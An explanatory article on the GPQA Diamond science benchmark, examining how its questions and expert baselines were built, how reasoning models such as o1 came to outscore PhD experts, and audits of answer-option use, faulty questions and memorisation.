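# How AI reasoning models passed PhD experts on the GPQA Diamond science test

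## What GPQA is and how the human scores were measured

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues, a team led from New York University, published it in November 2023 to test language models. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25 percent. "Google-proof" means that a capable person from another field will usually get the answer wrong even with web access and plenty of time. The standard version has 448 questions, but AI developers mostly report scores on the Diamond subset, a harder selection of 198.

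Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a documentation page for an open-source collection of AI tests, reprints one of the physics questions. The question describes two quantum states, one lasting a billionth of a second and the other ten times as long, and asks which of four energy gaps would let an observer tell them apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculate the uncertainty from the lifetimes (about two thirds of a millionth of an electronvolt for the shorter one), and see that only one of the four gaps is larger than that.

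According to the software vendor MindStudio, Rein was motivated by scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check a model's work in fields where they lack expertise. The team therefore tested both experts, whose agreement is evidence that a question has a right answer, and outsiders, whose failure is evidence that searching the web is not enough to find it.

In September 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that its new model o1 had outscored a group of PhD holders on Diamond. It was the first model to do so.

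o1 is a reasoning model, meaning a language model that its developers have trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for success) to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is the intermediate text that the model writes on the way to its final answer. Writing more of it takes more computation at the moment of answering, which researchers call test-time compute to keep it apart from the computation that goes into training. Developers score such models in two ways. Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of questions the model gets right on one try. Majority-vote accuracy, or cons@64, is the share it gets right when the testers collect 64 answers to each question and take the most common one. For o1 on Diamond the two came out almost equal, at 77.3 and 78.0 percent.

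### How a question came about

A specialist wrote each question and its four possible answers. Another specialist in the same field, the first expert validator, tried to answer it and sent back comments, which the writer used to revise the question once. A second expert validator then answered the revised version. Finally, three non-expert validators, who were skilled people from other fields, tried to answer it with access to the web.

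On one question about quantum information, the first validator admitted making a mistake and added that a solver could have reached the right option by elimination. The second objected that the wording attributed a set of operators to a quantum state when they belong to a quantum channel. The objection was sound, but the single round of revision was over, so the wording stayed the same.

The project cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein's rough breakdown is 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 for each of the two expert checks and 20 for each of the three non-expert attempts. That adds up to two hours of paid time, or close to $200 a question. In practice, the non-experts spent longer, averaging over 35 minutes a question. Rein attributes this to their interest and to the large bonuses the team paid for correct answers,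 so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain their low scores.

The team also released the times both experts took on each question. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), an attempt to rate AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, uses those times to estimate how long a GPQA question takes a person.

### What the experts and the outsiders scored

The expert validators chose the question writer's answer 65 percent of the time on the extended set, which contains every question the team collected before filtering. The other 35 percent of cases include both flawed questions and expert mistakes on sound ones. Some mistakes are unsurprising, since two people in the same subfield can know quite different things.

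To separate the two, the team read all the expert responses. In a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had admitted or described a mistake. A quarter of 35 percent is a little under 9 points, which raises the agreement rate from 65 to 74 percent.

The experts answered 65 percent of the questions correctly. The 74 percent figure also counts questions they got wrong but later recognized as mistakes, so it estimates how many questions have an answer that experts can agree on. A model gets no credit for correcting an answer afterwards, so 65 percent is the figure to compare with a model's score on the same questions.

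The non-experts scored 34 percent, nine points better than guessing. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), they had web access and more than half an hour per question.

### Why 78 against 65 is the wrong comparison

These figures don't carry over directly to the Diamond subset, because its questions were selected by how people answered them. A question was included only if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. In either case, most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong.

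The experts' 65 percent and the non-experts' 34 percent both come from the extended set, although *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of AI tests, attributes them to the 198 Diamond questions. Non-experts could not have scored 34 percent on Diamond. Three of them answered each question and at least two got it wrong, so their score could be no higher than 33.3 percent.

So o1's 78 percent and the PhD experts' 65 percent are scores on two different tests. The experts' score includes all the ambiguous or broken questions that the team later removed, and even a perfect scientist may miss the "right" answer to a broken question. o1 answered only the remaining questions, so the comparison favours the model.

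The filter also skewed the comparison in the other direction, because it discarded questions that outsiders could answer, and a model would probably have found many of those easy. The net effect on o1's score is unknown, because OpenAI's announcement covers only Diamond. The 13-point gap between 65 and 78 therefore can't be used to measure how far ahead the model was.

### The experts OpenAI recruited

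OpenAI had people with PhDs answer Diamond questions, so the human and machine scores came from the same set of questions. This makes it a better comparison than the one often cited. According to an extract from a *Nature* report, posted on the website Human Progress, OpenAI reported that the PhD holders scored just under 70 percent and o1 scored 78 percent, a difference of about 16 questions on the 198-question test.

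The claim about o1 rests on this expert baseline, the human score that a developer compares with a model's. OpenAI's announcement leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge the baseline: how many experts took part, how long they had, what the company paid them, whether they could look things up, and whether each answered questions in their own field.

How well the questions matched the experts' fields may matter most. By GPQA's standards, a cell biologist with a PhD is a non-expert in organic synthesis, and non-experts scored 34 percent on the extended set. Even a modest share of mismatched questions could lower an expert panel's score by several points. Less time or lower pay could do the same. Bonuses helped the GPQA team get its non-experts to spend more than 35 minutes per question, but it is unknown whether OpenAI's panel worked under similar conditions.

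The number of experts affects how much of the gap could be luck. If one expert answered each of the 198 questions once, and the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be about 4.4 points. An eight-point lead would then be a little under two standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Having several experts answer each question would strengthen the evidence, and comparing the experts and the model question by question might too, but both require data that the announcement does not contain.

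*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires developers to report, at a minimum, how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use, because people who lack time, tools or incentives may produce an artificially low baseline. The standard appeared almost a year after o1, so OpenAI broke no rule by leaving these details out. There is no sign that the company's panel was careless, but a hurried or poorly matched panel could also have scored just under 70, and the published record does not rule that out.

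It is unclear from these sources whether the 69.7 percent expert score came from the GPQA team or from OpenAI. Inspect Evals credits the GPQA team, listing 69.7 percent as the "human expert baseline from the paper", but gives 65 percent for PhD experts further up the same page. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) says that GPT-4 scored 39 percent when GPQA came out in 2023, "below the expert baseline of 70%". It does not say who measured that baseline, so a reader would naturally assume it was part of the original work. *Nature* reports that experts recruited by OpenAI scored just under 70 percent, which suggests this may be the same figure. A score of 69.7 percent equals 138 right answers out of 198, so it is consistent with each Diamond question being answered once, though other arrangements could also produce it.

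### The validators' own score on Diamond

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, gives another, much higher baseline for human experts on Diamond, 81.3 percent in its text and 81.2 percent in its chart. The chart identifies these experts as the expert validators. Their answers determined which questions went into Diamond, which makes the figure unreliable as a baseline.

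The rule for admission fixes much of the result in advance. Call q the share of Diamond questions that both validators got right. On the rest, exactly one of the two was right. Their combined accuracy is then

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

which cannot fall below 50 percent, however little the validators know. At 81.3 percent, q is about 63 percent: both experts were right on 124 of the 198 questions and only one was right on the other 74. (That gives 322 correct answers out of 396. No whole number of answers gives 81.2, so the figure in the text looks like the better one.)

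Some papers oversimplify the rule. *DualResearch* (2025), which presents a system for retrieving scientific information, describes Diamond as containing only questions on which the experts agreed unanimously, and Zollicoffer and colleagues likewise write that both experts had to be right. Under that rule, q would be 1 and the validators would necessarily have scored 100 percent. The baseline could be 81 percent only because the team also included questions on which one expert had made a demonstrable mistake.

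A simplified example shows how much this kind of selection can raise validators' scores. If two validators each have a chance p of answering any question correctly, independently of one another, and only the questions that at least one of them got right are kept, their accuracy on those questions is 1/(2 − p). Validators who would score 65 percent on the full set score 74 percent on the kept questions, and pure guessers go from 25 percent to 57 percent. The real rule was stricter, because a question that one validator got wrong was kept only if the wrong answer was a demonstrable mistake. Under these assumptions, a stricter rule raises the validators' score further.

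We should therefore expect new experts of the same quality, whose answers weren't used to choose the questions, to score below 81 percent on Diamond. The GPQA data can't show how far below, because both expert answers to each question were used to select it. OpenAI was right to bring in new people for this reason, and the selection effect alone makes a result near 70 percent unsurprising. The weakness of that baseline is that so little is known about how OpenAI obtained it.

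Which model first outscored the experts depends on the baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the 81.2 percent baseline and so names o3, a later OpenAI model that reached 87.7 percent in December 2024. By OpenAI's baseline, o1 was first, three months earlier. Because question selection inflates the 81.2 percent baseline, o1's failure to reach it is weak evidence that it was still behind a typical expert on these questions.

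## What the models scored and where the gain came from

OpenAI's announcement covers three models. GPT-4o was the company's standard model in September 2024. o1-preview was an early version of the reasoning model, available that day, and o1 was a stronger version that OpenAI had not yet released. Their scores on Diamond, in percent, were:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, single attempt | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
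| All subjects, majority of 64 answers | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Physics, single attempt | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| Chemistry, single attempt | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| Biology, single attempt | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |

The announcement doesn't give the number of questions in each subject, but its majority-vote percentages are consistent with 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology, which add up to 198.

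o1-preview's overall majority-vote score of 78.3 percent is probably a mistake. Its scores by subject work out to 77 right answers in physics, 56 in chemistry and 14 in biology, which makes 147 out of 198, or 74.2 percent. The same sum for o1 gives 155, or 78.3 percent. Someone may have put o1's figure in the wrong column, although that wouldn't explain where o1's reported overall score of 78.0 came from. The single-attempt scores all add up correctly, so they are safer to use.

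### A lead that came from physics

o1 got 92.8 percent of the physics questions right and 65.5 percent of the rest. The second figure is lower than the just under 70 percent that OpenAI's expert panel scored on the whole test.

The announcement doesn't give the panel's scores by subject, so it is unclear whether o1 beat the chemists and biologists. If the panel did equally well in all three subjects, o1 was about 20 questions ahead in physics, five behind in chemistry and level in biology, for an overall lead of 15. If the experts found chemistry as hard as the models did, o1 could have been ahead there too. OpenAI's claim that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" therefore applies to the average across subjects. Physics is the only subject in which o1 scored high enough to make a lead likely without more information about the panel.

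### How much of the lead could be luck

A score of 77.3 percent is about 153 right answers out of 198, and the experts' 69.7 percent is 138. A different 198 questions of the same difficulty would have given somewhat different scores. For a share p of right answers on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which comes to 3.0 points for o1 and 3.3 for the experts. The standard error of the difference is the 4.4 points mentioned earlier, so the lead of 7.6 points is 1.7 standard errors. If o1 and the panel were equally good, o1 would still come out this far ahead about one time in 23. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one point behind the experts to 16 points ahead.

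The lead of o1 over the experts is smaller in other runs. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists o1 at 73.2 percent. That is about 145 right answers, seven more than the experts, a gap of less than one standard error. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, which contains public code and results for standard tests, lists o1 at 75.7 percent. The column is labeled only "GPQA", but it is probably Diamond, because o1-preview's score of 73.3 matches its launch score on that test.

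The model may have changed between these runs. The database entry *o1*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, dates the public release to December 17, 2024, three months after the announcement. OpenAI also ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting for the launch scores, and outside testers may not have. The evidence fits o1 being level with the panel or somewhat ahead of it, but is too weak to show which.

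Later scores remove this doubt for reasoning models in general. The best score in autumn 2026 is 96.3 percent, which is 26.6 points, or more than seven standard errors, above the panel's score. It is also well above the expert validators' inflated 81.3 percent. Flaws in the panel might explain an eight-point gap, but they could hardly explain one of 26 points.

### Whether outsiders get the same scores

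Developers run these tests on their own models and have an interest in high scores. Epoch AI runs Diamond independently, usually 16 times per model, and averages the results. It asks each model to think step by step and end with the letter of its answer. A reply in the wrong format scores zero, which is why a few older models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Epoch AI compared its own scores with the published ones for eight leading models, one per developer. Most were close. Epoch AI measured 84.5% for GPT-5, while OpenAI reported 85.7%, and it measured 71.7% for the reasoning model R1, while DeepSeek reported 71.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. It also found no sign that developers were presenting majority-vote scores as single-attempt scores.

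But this check would miss a small amount of inflation. Epoch's standard errors range from 2 to 3.2 points, and its test only flags differences of at least about two standard errors, so a developer could overstate a score by four points, and in some cases six, without being flagged. For GPT-5, the test would detect a true inflation of three points only about a quarter of the time.

The standard errors are also larger than the uncertainty in comparing Epoch's scores with the developer's. With sixteen runs, random variation between runs should add well under one point of error. Most of the remaining error must come from the choice of questions. Epoch and the developer used the same questions, so that error should largely cancel out. Comparing answers question by question would be a much more precise test.

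Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, which is mildly suspicious. Excluding Mistral's score, which came from a third party, the published scores averaged 1.1 points higher. Given Epoch's standard errors, that gap could be due to chance, and it would hardly matter if it were real.

Outside testers also disagree with one another. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on generating new versions of test questions, includes scores on the original 198, averaged over five attempts. In percent, the results for four models were:

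| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI | Vals AI | *VeRA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 88.1 | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 69.4 | not tested |

Vals AI tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model's score on the same questions can evidently vary by three or four points depending on who runs the test and how.

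Sometimes the gap is much bigger. Anthropic claimed 65 percent for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55 percent, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the difference to evaluation settings, but it couldn't find the exact cause because developers often don't publish their prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't among the eight models in the comparison, which used only each developer's best model.

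Epoch AI measured o1-preview at 70 percent, with a standard error of 2.5 points, which put it level with the expert panel. OpenAI reported 73.3 percent. Differences of this size matter a good deal when judging whether the model or the experts were ahead in September 2024, but they have very little bearing on the comparison today.

### From 77 to 96 percent

Vals AI's table is useful for following the rise because one company ran all the tests. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.3 percent, and o1 scored 73.2. Later, o3 scored 84.1, GPT-5 scored 85.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 91.7. The February 2026 version of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 95.5, missing nine questions.

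After that there was little left to gain. When Vals AI last updated the table, on September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was still first, and 26 models had scored above 90 percent. Only 2.3 points, or four or five questions, separated the top eleven. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists slightly higher scores from its own runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3 percent at one thinking setting and 96.1 at another, and Gemini 3.8 Flash follows with 95.3. A model that scores 96.3 percent misses about seven questions, some of which may be faulty.

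Prices also fell as scores rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4 percent in Vals AI's run, 21 points more than o1, and Google charges roughly a twentieth of o1's price for input text and a sixteenth for output.

Researchers call a test saturated when the top models score this close to the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated", after "remarkable staying power". Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped Diamond from its main index on September 4 for the same reason, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Diamond as a legacy test. The company's science category uses research-level physics problems and multi-step research tasks instead. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models.

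### Training a model to think for longer

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 came from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kind of thinking that earned a reward. According to OpenAI, through this training o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

OpenAI found that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Its charts of this effect use AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. The clearest evidence for GPQA is in OpenAI's later results, which compare the same models at different levels of effort. o3-mini scored 67.6 percent at low effort, 74.9 at medium and 77.2 at high. The larger o3 scored 78.6, 82.8 and 83.4 at the same levels. Thinking time alone could therefore move o3-mini from just below the expert panel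 to well above it, although o3 gained only 0.6 points between medium and high effort.

Extra computation at answer time was not enough without o1's training. Choosing the majority answer from 64 attempts takes about 64 times as much computation as answering once, but it raised GPT-4o's score by only 5.5 points. With one answer per question, o1 scored 26.7 points higher than GPT-4o. Majority voting barely helped o1, which suggests that when it was wrong, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

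The longer thinking makes o1 slower. ARC Prize, which runs a different test, found that o1 took 70 hours on 400 public puzzles from that test, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes.

The subject scores fit this explanation fairly well. Physics scores rose by 33 points from GPT-4o to o1, and chemistry scores by 24.5. Many physics questions, like the one about quantum states and their lifetimes, need a chain of calculations, and a model that checks its steps should do better on those. Biology scores rose by less than eight points, but there were only 19 biology questions, so that is a difference of one or two right answers.

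Comparing two of Anthropic's models gives a rough split between the two causes. Epoch AI assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. If so, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with extended thinking off comes from the training, and the further gain from turning it on comes from the extra thinking. By this method the two contributed about equally. Vals AI's tests on Diamond fit this pattern, with 3.5 scoring 59.3 percent, 3.7 scoring 67.4 percent with thinking off and 75.3 percent with it on. Epoch's assumption may be wrong, because Anthropic describes 3.7 without extended thinking only as an "upgraded version" of 3.5 and may have improved other things as well.

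### How much computation the gain was worth

Before reasoning models, developers usually raised scores by using more computation in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. To measure the improvement, Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a quantity called the compute-equivalent gain.

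To make the estimate, the group collected scores and pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On Diamond, the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 raised the score about as much as a ninefold increase in pre-training compute would have, though o1 itself probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o.

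An earlier Epoch AI analysis gives a very different number. Epoch plotted Diamond scores against training compute for models from many developers and found that scores rose around 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, once models were large enough to do better than guessing. At that rate, o1's 26.7-point gain would take 26.7/12 = 2.2 tenfold increases, or about 170 times the compute.

The two estimates differ because they use different slopes. A factor of 9 for 26.7 points implies about 28 points per tenfold increase, more than twice the pooled rate. The pooled slope is probably too shallow for this purpose because it mixes developers and years, putting efficient recent models with little compute beside older ones with a lot. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42 percent with about a twentieth of the estimated compute of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 33. Pairs like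 this flatten the line, but they aren't evidence that compute is useless. Most of the models also scored below 60 percent, so extending a straight line to 77 ignores the steep middle of an S-shaped curve.

The curve for GPT models probably errs in the other direction. Each generation had better methods and data as well as more compute, but the curve credits all of the improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so o1's gain looks equivalent to a smaller increase in compute than it was. Epoch AI acknowledges that neglecting other algorithmic progress could lead it to underestimate the gain. The curve also has few data points, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute GPT-4o took. The same method applied to Claude gave estimates from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

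So 9 is better read as a cautious estimate than as a measurement, and 170 is probably much too high. Epoch thinks even the lower figure is plausibly a bigger gain on these tests than the one from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

### Whether compute trends predicted the crossing

A forecaster in mid-2024 who looked only at compute could have expected models to reach the expert panel's score eventually, but would have had trouble saying when. GPT-4o was 19 points short, and closing that gap would take about 40 times more compute at the pooled rate, or about five times more at the rate implied by the GPT curve. OpenAI then closed it with hardly any extra training compute.

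GPT-4.5 offers a rough check on how models would have scored without reasoning training. OpenAI released a preview of it in February 2025. It had no reasoning training but probably took more compute than its predecessors, and it scored 69.5 percent in OpenAI's results, almost the same as the panel. The older approach therefore seems to have caught up with the experts about five months after o1. By then OpenAI had reported 87.7 percent for o3, so reasoning training mattered more for how far models surpassed the experts than for whether they matched them.

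Forecasting from past scores would have worked better than forecasting from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single scale of model capability, then projected the trend forward from the start of September 2024, just before o1. Their forecast for the following year was slightly too low, which they attribute to reasoning models. On their scale, o1 was 0.51 units above GPT-4o, equal to about eleven months of progress at the best models' usual rate of about 0.55 units a year.

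They also looked for a change in the rate of progress and found that it had almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their best estimate for the date of the change is April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. The method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. But every model that set a new high on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a forecaster could not have predicted that from the compute figures of mid-2024.

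## Experiments and audits that test what the score measures

Reasoning training raised scores on Diamond, but a multiple-choice score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with science. A model might work backwards from the four options or remember the questions from its training data. Researchers have tested several such explanations, though often on older models or on tests other than GPQA.

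### Answering without the options

For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues gave four models all 198 Diamond questions without the answer choices, producing 792 free-form answers. Two of the researchers graded these against the official answers, using web search and calculators and spending about five minutes on each question.

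Many of the questions don't work without answer choices, because some leave it unclear what kind of answer to give and others have more than one right answer. The graders judged 126 of the 198 questions suitable. On those, the team compared 17 models' free-answer scores with their multiple-choice scores, using a language model to check each free answer against the official one. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percent without the choices, and the best models scored 60 percent. All of the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so today's best models would probably do better.

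Part of the fall comes from the loss of lucky guesses. A model that knows the answers to 60 percent of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score 70 percent on average. The paper doesn't make clear whether "20%" means percentage points or a proportion of the score. If it means a proportion, the best models scored at least 75 percent on the multiple-choice version, which leaves at least 5 points that guessing can't explain. If it means percentage points, they scored at least 80 percent, which leaves at least 10.

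Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, have a formula for this remainder, which they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here k is the number of options, A_MC is the model's score when it sees them, and A_FT is its score when it has to answer freely. Take a model that scores 80 percent with four options and 65 percent without:

E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.0625

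Guessing accounts for almost nine points of the 15-point gap, and about six are left over.

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including Diamond, and varied when the models saw the options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they started thinking, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. These figures cover the whole collection, much of which is school-level science and mathematics, so they don't show how large the effect is on Diamond. Some of the gap may also come from the grading, because the program that marked the free-form answers compared numbers and formulas and could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

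Reasoning models sometimes answered a question correctly with the answer options and incorrectly without them. Only about 23 percent of these cases have the innocent explanation that the model made a small calculation error and then picked the nearest option. In the rest, the options helped the model in some other way.

GPQA's human experts saw the same answer options and could also use elimination, as one validator noted about the quantum information question. The options therefore don't obviously favor o1 over the experts, although they probably raise both scores. Chandak and colleagues did not test people without the options, so it is unclear whose score would fall more if they were removed.

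A more serious worry is that a model could choose the right answer without understanding the question. Chandak and colleagues tested this by training a small model to pick the answer from the options alone. On SuperGPQA, a larger test whose makers used language models to help write it, the small model scored 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. But the original GPQA team took explicit measures against such shortcuts, and these seem to have partly worked, since the non-experts also saw the options and did little better than guessing.

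In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 models on three tests, again including SuperGPQA but not GPQA. Reasoning significantly improved scores in 25 of the 36 model-test pairs when the models saw the question and the answer options, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. If reasoning mainly helped models exploit the options, it should have helped about as often in both cases.

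The models sometimes relied on shallow cues in the answer options. One question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without seeing the question, picked the car engine because the other three objects belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy stopped working. In other cases the model guessed what the question was and then answered it. On a test of school science, these reconstructed questions matched the real one 83 percent of the time when the model chose correctly, and 9 percent when it didn't. This evidence relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they chose, but reconstructing a question does take some knowledge of the subject.

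Better use of the answer options may explain part of o1's 27-point gain over GPT-4o, but is unlikely to explain most of it. GPT-4o had the options too, so they would have to raise o1's score by over 13 points more than they raised GPT-4o's.

### Asking the same question 100 times

A model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured how often this happens by asking GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini every Diamond question 100 times. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o was right more than half the time on about 47 percent of the questions. It was right at least 90 times on 36 percent, and all 100 times on 30 percent.

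Meincke and colleagues point out that the last figure is not significantly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. This comparison is a little misleading, because the standard requires a correct answer on all 100 attempts at a question. A guesser would score 25 percent only by picking one answer to each question and repeating it. Someone who guessed afresh each time would score close to zero. GPT-4o was inconsistent, but it was very reliable on some questions.

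Small changes in wording had large effects on single questions. Switching between "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These effects canceled out over the whole test, but removing the instruction about how to format the answer cut the share of questions that GPT-4o always got right by almost nine points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that choices like these arise at every stage of testing, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

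Neither of the models that Meincke and colleagues tested is a reasoning model, but o1's launch scores, 77.3 percent on single attempts and 78.0 percent by majority vote, allow a rough check of its consistency. On the 22 percent of questions where o1's most common answer was wrong, it can have given the right answer in at most half of its tries. To average 77.3 percent overall, it must have been right in at least about 85 percent of its tries on the other questions. The true figure is probably higher. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives a minimum of only 51 percent.

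So o1 was fairly consistent on the questions it could answer, though these two scores can't show how many it would get right every time. Inconsistency doesn't bias the comparison with the experts, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time gets half the credit for it on average. Inconsistency matters more to someone who plans to ask a question once and rely on the answer.

### Faulty questions and the accuracy ceiling

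Rein is confident that some Diamond questions contain mistakes, but thinks they don't make the test useless because they affect only the top of the scale.

The argument is easiest to follow on the extended set, where the experts' 74 percent agreement suggests that up to a quarter of the questions are faulty. A model that improves from 40 to 70 percent on such a test is probably getting better at science, since it should learn to answer the sound questions before it learns to match the official answers to the faulty ones. Above 74 percent, which Rein calls the accuracy ceiling, gains may come from predicting question writers' mistakes. The argument assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions first, which seems likely but is hard to check.

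A faulty question can still have a predictable answer. The quantum information question was worded incorrectly, and according to Rein, one of its coefficients was also wrong. A physicist told Rein that he could still tell which option the writer intended. A model that picks this option shows some knowledge of physics and some ability to infer what the writer meant.

The ceiling on Diamond should be well above 74 percent because of the stricter expert check. Two experts can still agree with a wrong answer by accident, or because they share the writer's misconception. Rein thinks this is rare but hasn't measured it.

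A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often two experts would both match a faulty question's official answer by chance. Suppose that 26 percent of the original questions were faulty, and that experts matched the official answer to those one time in four. To score 65 percent overall, they must have been right on 79 percent of the sound questions. Among the questions where both experts matched the official answer, between 3 and 4 percent would then be faulty. The percentage would be higher if the experts shared misconceptions.

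Epoch AI's estimate is higher. According to LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI tests, the group thinks about 8 percent of Diamond questions (about 16) may be invalid and at least 90 percent are valid. If 8 percent are invalid, the ceiling would be near 92 percent.

The best models now score above that. If 16 questions are faulty, a model that misses only seven questions in total must match the official answer on at least nine of the faulty ones. Random guessing would match four on average, and would match nine or more less than 1 percent of the time. Either fewer than 16 questions are faulty, or the models are good at predicting the writers' mistakes, or they have seen the answers. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to read much into a rise from 94 to 96 percent.

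Faulty questions didn't matter much in September 2024, because o1 and OpenAI's expert panel both scored far below the ceiling. If 16 questions were faulty and both sides matched the official answer on the same number of them, o1's lead would be 8.2 points on the sound questions, compared with 7.6 on the full set.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a self-described "forensic audit", goes much further and accuses Diamond of "severe scientific insolvency". A very large number of errors in the official answers would be hard to reconcile with current scores. Models from several companies match those answers more than 90 percent of the time, so they would all have to be making the same errors.

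In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe a more systematic way to find bad questions. They reason that if a test measures one ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do well on each question. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right is therefore suspicious, and an expert should review it. On nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the flagged questions turned out to be flawed.

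In their example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 5 percent of the questions are invalid. Correcting for them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second among the models compared. Errors could easily change the rankings on Diamond too, because the leading models' scores are so close.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics can mislead when a test measures several abilities, so the method would need some care on GPQA, which covers three sciences. o1 scored 28 points higher in physics than in chemistry, so a question that looks odd beside the rest of the test may just require a different kind of knowledge.

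### Whether models have memorized the questions

GPQA's questions are not secret. Inspect Evals reprints the one about the two quantum states, which also appears in full in the report by Meincke and colleagues. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, so their training data may well include some of the questions and answers, a problem known as contamination.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to see which kinds become saturated. They found no meaningful difference between tests with public questions and tests with private ones. This is some indirect evidence about how much leaked questions matter, because if leaks were the main cause of saturation, the public tests should saturate faster.

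This is weak evidence about GPQA, partly because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The measure of saturation is another problem. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, and S comes close to 1 when the top scores are almost the same. To keep very large tests from dominating, the paper calculates SE from the square root of the number of questions, so Diamond's 198 questions count as about 14. The top eleven models in Vals AI's table are within 2.3 points of each other, so S is at least 0.93. The paper classes an S of 0.9 or higher as very high saturation.

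But S would be just as high if all five models had memorized the answers as if they had learned the science. It measures how close together the models are, and contamination could raise all their scores equally.

Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that a public test can lose its value even if no answers leak. Developers keep using the same test to decide which methods work, so their models gradually become suited to its style of question. Older benchmarks in the study were somewhat more saturated, which fits this explanation, but the trend was not statistically significant.

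The rise in scores with thinking time is better evidence against memorization. o3-mini scored almost ten points higher at high effort than at low, although it had memorized the same material in both cases, and a memorized answer shouldn't need much thought. Longer thinking could help a model recall a partly memorized answer, so this doesn't rule out contamination, but a gain this large looks more like the result of working the problems out.

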